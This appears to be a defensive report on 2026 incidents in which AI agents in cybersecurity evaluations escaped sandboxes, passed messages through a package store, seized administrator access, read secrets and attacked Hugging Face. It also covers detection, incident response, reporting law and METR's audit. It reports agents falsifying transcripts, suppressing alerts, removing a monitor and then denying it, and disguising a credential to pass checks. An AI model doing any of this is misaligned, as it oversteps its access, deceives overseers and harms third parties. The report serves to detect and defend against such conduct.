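The main accounts of the 2026 incidents do not describe any agent copying its developer's model weights. OpenAI's narrative of the attack on Hugging Face lists credentials, private datasets and source code among the things its agents obtained. METR's sequence of the main events includes no transfer of weights. Air and colleagues note that an earlier case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox, also involved no transfer of weights.

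This is reassuring, but it does not show that agents could not have reached the weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained access tokens for the services that manage its secrets and user permissions. Protecting weights depends on the same kinds of service. The agents also created connections that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet. METR's investigation did not cover that day.

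OpenAI responded by restricting the models as well as the network. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the internal research model's family and had locked the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another saved version that had seen little use. It then moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them. Because a laboratory can overlook a copy in this way, it needs a complete list of its weights before an incident so that it can lock them all.

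Locking the weights also made the incident harder to study. METR could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Investigators could read what the agents had done but could not repeat the evaluation under different conditions to find out why. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping one encrypted copy on an isolated cluster for experiments and requiring two people to approve each use.

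## Detecting and stopping an unauthorised exchange

Between late May and 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected signs of the agents' activity four times. Only the last detection led the company to stop the evaluation, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Better monitoring would have helped, but OpenAI's responders had identified the message board two weeks before the attack, so a laboratory also has to decide in advance what its staff will do when they see such a sign.

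### Four signals at OpenAI

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed other cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report does not describe any response to this sighting or explain why there was none.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which ones are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI does not explain why, but the staff may have thought the sweep was part of the task, since network scanning is normal in a test of hacking skills. The agents had gained administrator access to the store on 26 June, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only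 on 5 July.

That discovery followed the store's failure late on 4 July. Responders found an account that agents had created for themselves and other signs of administrator-level control. They acted within the day but treated the problem as a compromised server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that a message board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

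The alert of 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, concerned unusual requests about identities and permissions. It pointed to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which may be why it received more attention. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

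Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company took a week to learn of the breach. That is fair for July, but on 27 June the monitoring worked and the weak point was the decision that followed.

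OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The complaint also states that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert came first and Hugging Face supplied the confirmation. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

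Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack. That alone would probably not have been enough, since agents started a new board even after the store was rebuilt.

### What to watch for

The events of 2026 suggest several signals that a laboratory can check automatically.

| Signal | Example from 2026 | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
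| An account that only needs to read writes something | Agents posted notes in May with the credential for installing software | A faulty installation program |
| A cache gains unusual names or far more entries than expected | The main July board left about 1.2 million entries | A large new job |
| One run reads what another wrote | Agents answered one another's requests | Both runs need the same package |
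| Somebody uses a decoy credential | None known; OpenAI began adding decoys afterwards | An agent tries every credential it finds |
| A run scans the network or asks about permissions | The alerts of 27 June and 19 July | The task calls for it |

Writes by read-only users are the easiest to check, but a laboratory should not rely on the permissions it thinks it has granted. METR found that the July agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. The detector therefore has to check what changed in the store, including side effects of ordinary requests.

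Unauthorised exchange through a package store is fairly simple to detect, because the laboratory knows what the store should contain. A program can compare every new entry with the catalogue of real packages and flag any that are not in it. The laboratory can also monitor how fast the store grows. A cache normally keeps one copy of a package however many runs request it, so it should grow slowly once it holds the popular packages. If it gains thousands of entries an hour while the tasks stay the same, the laboratory should find out why.

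The best evidence of an exchange is a run reading an item that another run created and that is not a known package. The laboratory can detect this only if each run has its own credential, so that the store records which run made each request.

A decoy credential opens nothing and alerts the laboratory when someone tries it. No task requires it, so false alarms should be rare. Decoys are more useful if each run gets a different one. If run 412 in the example laboratory tries the decoy placed in run 7's sandbox, the credential must have passed between them, whatever route it took. Decoys have to look real. The laboratory should also keep them out of anything that affects a training reward, or the model may learn to recognise and avoid them.

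People outside the company may notice an exchange first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report that six independent investigators had found OpenAI's agents leaving messages on ten websites besides the German wiki. Internal searches can miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents like those at OpenAI and found three. Later, while preparing material for METR, its staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

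### The false-alarm problem

Suppose 10 of the example laboratory's 1,000 runs are communicating, and a detector catches 90% of communicating runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 9 of the 10 communicating runs and about 10 of the other 990, so a flagged run is slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a real exchange.

In general, if k of N runs communicate, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged runs that are really communicating is

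d × k / (d × k + f × (N − k)).

In the example, 48% of flags are correct. Raising the detection rate to 99% increases this share only to 50%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% increases it to 65%. The share falls as exchanges become rarer. If only two runs were communicating, it would be 15%.

Comparing runs helps because an exchange always involves at least two. The laboratory can drop a flag unless another flagged run used the same unusual item in a shared service. Suppose 5% of the innocent flagged runs match another flagged run in this way by coincidence.

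| Method | Communicating runs flagged | Innocent runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run judged alone | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Runs compared, all ten on one board | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Runs compared, five separate pairs | 8.1 | 0.5 | 94% |

The comparison lowers the detection rate only slightly when the runs share a board, because each has nine possible partners. When the runs are in separate pairs, it succeeds only if the detector catches both members of a pair, which happens 81% of the time. The 5% figure is an assumption, and it would be much too low if a broken package sent hundreds of innocent runs to the same unusual place. Comparing the flagged runs with others on the same task would help identify such a fault.

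The total number of flags can also indicate an exchange. With no exchange, the detector would flag about 10 of the 1,000 runs, and the chance of 19 or more flags would be below 1%. A day with 19 flags therefore deserves attention even if nobody can tell which of them are real.

A growing group is easier to detect than a pair. METR counted more than 50 agents on the July board within hours. A detector that caught only 10% of communicating agents would have had a 99% chance of catching at least one of 50, provided its misses were independent. But in an evaluation of 20,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 20 innocent agents alongside the one real case, which would be easy to dismiss without a comparison.

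Staff time also limits how many false alarms a laboratory can handle. If the example laboratory completes its 1,000 runs in a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces ten false alarms, which take five hours to clear at half an hour each. DeepSeek's production unit has handled about three million sandboxes in a day. If each sandbox held one run, the same rate would produce 30,000 false alarms, which would take staff 15,000 hours to clear. To keep the total to ten a day, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one run in 300,000. At that scale, a program has to compare the runs before a person sees any alert.

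How certain staff must be before they act depends on the cost of acting. If a flag has a probability p of being correct, a pause costs c, and letting a real exchange continue costs L, they should pause when

p × L > c.

At 48%, a pause is worthwhile if the exchange would do slightly more than twice as much harm as the pause. That condition is easy to meet when staff pause one run for an hour, but harder to meet when they stop tens of thousands of runs. A laboratory that can pause only a few suspicious runs can therefore act on much weaker evidence. OpenAI is developing a tool that halts evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

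### OpenAI's expanded monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly in agents that wrote code for its own staff, and less in research runs like those in ExploitGym. The company has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model uses tools. The monitors check the model's available reasoning, individual actions and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

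OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, it would have paused the runs by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule applies only to alerts that someone has classed as severe, and the first 30 minutes begin when a monitor detects the activity, which may be long after it started.

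OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour. Its technical report also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged half of all runs would have caught these agents too. Even when responders know about a problem, they may not stop the run. On 27 June, they knew about the board and let the run continue.

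The same caution applies to auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, a Romanian article based on OpenAI's incident reports, says monitoring detected the behaviour in about 15 minutes and a researcher began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Detection was well within the target, but stopping the run took longer than it would take to copy the example laboratory's weights out over a one-gigabit connection.

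Playtech also describes a case from 27 May in which a model disguised a credential to get it past automated checks and put it in a public code repository. The monitoring identified the run, but the researcher working with the model noticed the problem before the alert arrived.

### Monitoring that agents can reach

The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* that two agents working on OpenAI's internal code weakened the company's monitoring in October. One suppressed alerts, and the other left a monitor out of some code it was copying and later wrongly denied it. OpenAI says both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The company has no satisfying explanation and is testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify doing so.

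OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), neither triggered an automatic stop because neither reached the highest severity level. The company has since enabled auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it is building a system that ends any workload running without its required monitoring.

When alerts were suppressed, the monitor kept running and recording its findings, but the researcher received nothing, just as in a run with no problems. A laboratory can tell the two apart by sending a harmless test event through every monitor at regular intervals and treating a missing alert as an alarm. If the test runs every ten minutes, a disabled monitor goes unnoticed for at most ten minutes plus the time an alert normally takes to arrive. The monitored agents must not be able to change the test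 or its schedule. OpenAI plans automated checks that regularly test its controls.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts in its dataset, although all the cases it saw were small. A laboratory should therefore compare transcripts with records from outside the sandbox, such as network equipment logs. For example, a large upload in those logs during an apparent pause in the transcript is a warning sign.

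### The order of response

Once staff have enough evidence of an exchange, the order of their actions matters, because some steps destroy what the next one needs.

1. Stop the runs. Suspending them is better than ending them, since it keeps the contents of memory. Agents that are still running can copy data, warn others or create new accounts while staff work on the remaining steps.
2. Preserve the records. Staff copy the transcripts, the storage of every affected service and the network logs to a place that no run can reach.
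3. Revoke the credentials. This includes every credential the agents could have read, as well as the keys that a service uses to create new ones.
4. Rebuild the services from trusted copies, and change whatever allowed the exchange.
5. Remove leftovers, including files, accounts and programs on systems that staff did not rebuild, before any run starts again.

Staff may have to depart from this order. If agents are using a stolen credential to attack another company, staff should revoke it at once, even if some runs are still active. The laboratory can also cut the network connection while it looks for the runs, but agents inside may still be able to communicate with each other.

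OpenAI's response in early July was incomplete because the rebuild did not remove the agents' reasons for wanting a board. On 13 July, agents took control of the rebuilt store and obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials. OpenAI did not notice, so it had no reason to replace the key or search for what the agents had left behind.

That leftover key let the second group of agents regain administrator access on 19 July. OpenAI observes that these agents did not need to maintain persistent access because they could create new credentials at any time. Deleting their accounts would therefore not have kept them out while the old key still worked.

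The clean-up began in the first hours of 20 July. Responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and ended six programs that agents had started. They also began a full rebuild of the compromised machines, database and storage. A search alone would have been risky. If responders had a 95% chance of finding each of the 333 repositories and accounts, they would have missed about 17 on average, and one missed administrator account can be enough to restore the rest. Rebuilding removes anything a search misses, provided the copies used are clean.

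A laboratory needs help from other organisations to clean up what its agents leave outside its own systems. OpenAI's agents had stored files in another organisation's customer account, and OpenAI preserved those files before having them removed. It could not revoke Hugging Face's credentials itself. A laboratory therefore has to contact affected companies during the response, without waiting for a final report.

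### Who must be told

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require AI developers to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of them requires a laboratory to report an exchange between agents merely because the laboratory's own rules forbid it.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
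| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that developers must report "critical safety incidents". Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, gives autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour as examples, but the statute is narrower. It covers theft of model weights and loss of control if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if a model deceives its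 developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An exchange that stays inside the laboratory could count only under the rule on deception. Agents that openly leave notes in a package store would not meet it. The July agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts come closer, but the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that amounts to deceiving the developer. Even the attack on Hugging Face may not meet the other definitions, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale they require.

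SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state. A serious internal exchange could belong in such a summary even if it did not require an incident report.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. The company has in mind incidents in which a model could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, so an exchange within the laboratory would still not count. The company also wants better protection against models that get around internal security controls.

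The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. An ordinary message board would hardly qualify, but agents having administrator access to a laboratory's cloud infrastructure might. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model is on the market. That could exempt the internal research model, but the argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so the amended act will probably leave a similar gap.

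The legislators behind the California and New York laws do not consider those laws sufficient. In September, they and a colleague from Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact that outsiders would verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

For now, companies disclose most internal incidents voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes how the company would track, investigate and disclose unexpected model behaviour. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. Unauthorised coordination between runs is to become one of the triggers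 for escalation inside the company, whether or not any law requires a report.

The voluntary reports cover only some of the cases. Playtech counted nine on OpenAI's page and noted that the company does not present the list as complete. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The two counts may use different definitions. The title of the state's complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the company has been working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

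## Auditing what was exchanged

Nobody outside OpenAI can reconcile its published incident reports with the much larger number of cases that California alleges. That would require an audit, which reconstructs events from stored records and checks how much those records leave out. The fullest public example is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July message board. It covered one board over a few days, but METR published much of its method, including its mistakes.

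### From stored entries to messages

The agents had left their messages in a cache inside the package store. OpenAI copied this cache on 20 July, and the copy contained about 20 million files and folders. The names of the agents' messages began in the same way, so METR could separate about 1.2 million likely messages from the rest. METR and an OpenAI researcher then examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Even so, most of these entries were traces of cheating, and METR estimates that fewer than 5% of them came from ordinary use of the store.

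To rebuild the files that agents had cut up, METR grouped the pieces that seemed to belong together, put them in order and tried to open the result. It recovered 4,489 complete files and found clear signs of another 1,366 that were incomplete or damaged. Together, these files account for 87% of the 1.2 million entries.

METR estimates that there were about 63,000 separate messages, though the categories in its appendix add up to 70,677. Another method, which started from the transcripts instead of the board, gave about 110,000, but METR thinks that figure includes many messages that agents tried and failed to post.

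Many messages were impossible to understand on their own. METR matched them with about 1,300 transcripts to find out who had written a message, who had read it and what the reader did next.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance by checking the date on its machine. It tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time.

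However, the known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered periods where times were easy to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, enough to reverse the order of two events. One agent seemed to have altered its transcript before the board existed, but METR believes this is an error in its own analysis.

### Checking for missing transcripts

An auditor who receives 1,300 transcripts also has to find out how many are missing. To do this, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. A message with no matching action suggests that a transcript is missing.

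An early version of this check changed the investigation. In the first week of August, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them to their authors. With so few messages, the true traceable share could have been from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning Hugging Face and traced 25%, which narrows the range to 20–30%.

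METR warned in its draft that the set might be missing important events. OpenAI then used a simpler rule to assemble a larger set, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. METR repeated the check on the new set.

| Result | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the run and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the run but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the run | 1 |

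METR's detailed breakdown of the middle group lists seven messages, apparently because one fits two descriptions. Most date from after a transcript ended, or from a stretch that a run lost when its container was reset.

### What a sample of 100 can establish

Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of all messages whose authors are in the set. If the sample is random, the chance of tracing all n messages is cⁿ. When c is so low that this chance falls below 5%, a perfect result would be surprising. The lower limit for c, with 95% confidence, is therefore

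c = 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 messages, the limit is 97%. Even if all 100 have authors in the set, up to 3% of the full 70,000, or about 2,100 messages, could have authors outside it. A perfect result on 300 messages would raise the limit to 99%, and reaching 99.9% would take about 3,000.

If the auditor traces only k of the n messages, coverage has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the value of c at which tracing k or more would have a probability of just 2.5%:

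Σ C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = k to n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages from n. The same sum from i = 0 to k gives the upper limit.

| Messages traced out of 100 | Coverage, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | At least 97.0% |
| 99 (METR, run found) | 94.6% to over 99.9% |
| 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 93 (METR, exact action found) | 86.1% to 97.1% |

METR concludes that the runs in its set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. This wording is slightly too confident, because the best estimate is 99% but the sample doesn't quite rule out 95%. METR also estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of these agents' activity on the board, which fits the last row of the table. A separate calculation put the activity lost to container resets at 3% to 4%.

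The check can miss agents that wrote little. Suppose the transcripts of 60 of the 1,200 agents were missing, and each of those agents had written ten messages. They would be 5% of the agents but would have written less than 1% of the messages, and a sample of 100 messages would have a 42% chance of including none of theirs. If the auditor drew 100 agents' names from the board instead, the sample would include at least one of the 60 about 99% of the time. Neither method would detect an agent that only read messages.

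A sample from one board also cannot reveal exchanges elsewhere. METR's searches suggested that these agents' other channels carried only a small minority of the traffic. But other OpenAI agents left data on a university's link shortener and a high-school teacher's chemistry site, according to ITPro. Sampling the package store would not have led an auditor to either site.

METR's evidence has a larger gap before 6 July. METR saw one transcript from that period and no messages from the earlier board, and it relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

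Finally, the check depends on the AI system that does the tracing. If that system attributes a message to the wrong run instead of reporting that it found no source, coverage looks higher than it is. An auditor can test for this by removing a few transcripts whose messages are in the sample and checking that the system reports no source for those messages.

### Altered transcripts

METR found altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, and all of them were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed known cases, including one by the agent that started the main board. METR noticed the problem only on its third visit, after an earlier search for deception did not detect it.

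Very successful falsification might leave no evidence. METR considers it unlikely that this happened, because it would expect to see some attempts that went further than the small tests but fell short of a perfect forgery, and it saw none.

Laboratories therefore have to keep their records where agents cannot reach them. During the July events, agents often edited or deleted logs inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read because a separate system had recorded them. In October, METR argued that laboratories should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

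The copy of the board is less certain to be intact. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the store, so the agents could have changed or deleted messages. METR thinks they probably did not, because they had little reason to and it saw no earlier attempt to delete a message succeed. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

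### Logs that reveal changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Software enforces this rule, so an agent with administrator access might be able to switch it off. A hash chain adds a second protection because it can reveal changes, although it cannot prevent them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

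hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the entry, hᵢ its fingerprint and H the hash function.

A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. Each entry is written as a number, and its fingerprint is the remainder after adding 31 times the previous fingerprint and dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0. Suppose the example laboratory's package store logs three events, and someone later changes the second to blame run 13 for run 12's upload.

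| Entry | As a number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 7 fetches item 412 | 7412 | 433 | 433 |
| Run 12 uploads item 530 | 12530, changed to 13530 | 31 | 34 |
| Run 7 fetches item 530 | 7530 | 515 | 608 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its fingerprint no longer matches. A forger who controls the log could replace the old fingerprints with 34 and 608, and the chain would look consistent again. The laboratory therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside, such as an auditor. An auditor who already holds 515 will notice the change.

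The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find a false entry that still gives 515. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. With such a function, a matching fingerprint is strong proof that nobody has changed, removed, inserted or reordered any entry it covers since it was made. Later entries have no protection until the next fingerprint leaves the laboratory. If the laboratory sends one every minute, a forger has at most a minute to alter an entry before a fingerprint covers it.

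A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system recorded it. It might have settled whether agents changed the board on 19 July, if the laboratory had been sending fingerprints out. It would not have exposed the altered transcripts, because the records were already false when they entered the log.

It also proves nothing about events that nobody recorded. If runs 7 and 12 had exchanged a credential through shared hardware, the three entries would be intact, but the exchange would not appear in them. An auditor can find some omissions by comparing independent records, though not exchanges that none of the recording systems can observe. For example, if the store logs 10,000 requests in an hour while the network equipment counts 10,040, the auditor has 40 requests to explain.

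### AI systems as analysts

Most of METR's transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was three million, the 1,300 transcripts contained almost three billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 100 working years.

METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. The analysis used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

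The AI analysts made errors that METR did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at about 50%.

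METR also found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, that analyst suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

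GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of the errors but could not have finished in the time available.

Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Fresh instances of that model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the results of single actions without the earlier context. Anthropic did this to study the model, but an auditor could use the same idea. One analyst would read only the actions and their results, another would also read the reasoning, and a person would examine the cases where they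 disagreed.

Two analysts also make it possible to estimate how much both have missed. If the first finds a cases, the second finds b, and m cases are on both lists, the total is roughly

a × b / m.

Suppose one analyst finds 40 runs in the example laboratory that took part in an exchange, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are still missing. The formula assumes that the analysts miss cases independently. Two instances of one model probably miss many of the same cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A model from another developer would be a better second analyst.

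### The incident Anthropic missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a search of 141,000 transcripts. The transcripts were meant to cover every cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude might have reached the internet, but they left out the set that contained a fourth incident, so reading them more carefully would not have found it.

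Anthropic then ran a much broader search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that there are no more. By the formula for a perfect sample, four out of four is compatible with a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an undiscovered incident. Because the first stage looked for internet access, it might not flag agents that exchanged data only through an internal service.

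Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. It later restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real had little effect on the behaviour of the model in the most serious incident until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now concludes that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

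METR could not test the internal research model in this way, so its account of the July agents' motives relies more on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and added one of the seven questions. METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR accepted the credits but no payment. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report says so.

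METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting in outside investigators after an incident. It acknowledges that these pressures affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its claims.

Some critics went further than David Duvenaud, who complained about limited access. They argued that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated can edit the report and decide whether the investigators may return. They also objected to the short list of questions and to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack.

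The narrow scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. METR could at least mark where OpenAI had removed something, but it was not allowed to assess OpenAI's response. The public therefore knows about the decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June only because OpenAI disclosed it.

METR still had some influence over its access. On 3 August, it proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with what METR already had because collecting more would take too long. After the completeness check showed how much was missing, OpenAI provided most of what METR asked for. A company that wants a credible report has reason to cooperate when investigators can publish the limits of their data.

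The terms were somewhat better than in earlier work. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an openly available model under a nondisclosure agreement that required the company to approve the published post. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four incidents goes further than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information.

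Just before the OpenAI investigation began, METR proposed a standard for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, giving them complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models. At OpenAI, METR eventually received nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it was never able to run the main model.

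### The minimum records

Even an auditor with full access needs records that the laboratory began keeping before the incident. The gaps in the 2026 investigations suggest the minimum that a laboratory should record.

| Record | What the auditor needs it for | Problem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of all runs, with model version, task and credential | Knowing which transcripts should exist | Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts |
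| Full transcripts, with a time for every action | Putting events in order | METR had to estimate the times |
| Log of which run wrote or read each item in a shared service | Linking senders and recipients | METR had to search for authors message by message |
| Network log from outside the sandbox | Finding false or missing actions in transcripts | METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly |
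| Copies of shared storage from before any clean-up | Finding exchanges that no transcript mentions | METR saw no messages from before 6 July |
| Rules and permissions in force at the time | Deciding whether an exchange was unauthorised | OpenAI's shared credential allowed more than the company intended |
| Encrypted copy of the model | Testing explanations of its behaviour | METR could not run the internal research model |

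Storage is a minor obstacle. If the example laboratory's 1,000 transcripts contain three million tokens each, at about four bytes per token, they take up about 12 gigabytes. Keeping them safe is harder, because they may contain working credentials and private data.

The auditor should also keep a record of the audit, including the rule for selecting transcripts, the instructions to AI analysts and every search, whether or not it found anything. METR's investigators ran several searches on their first visit that they could no longer recall when they wrote their report.
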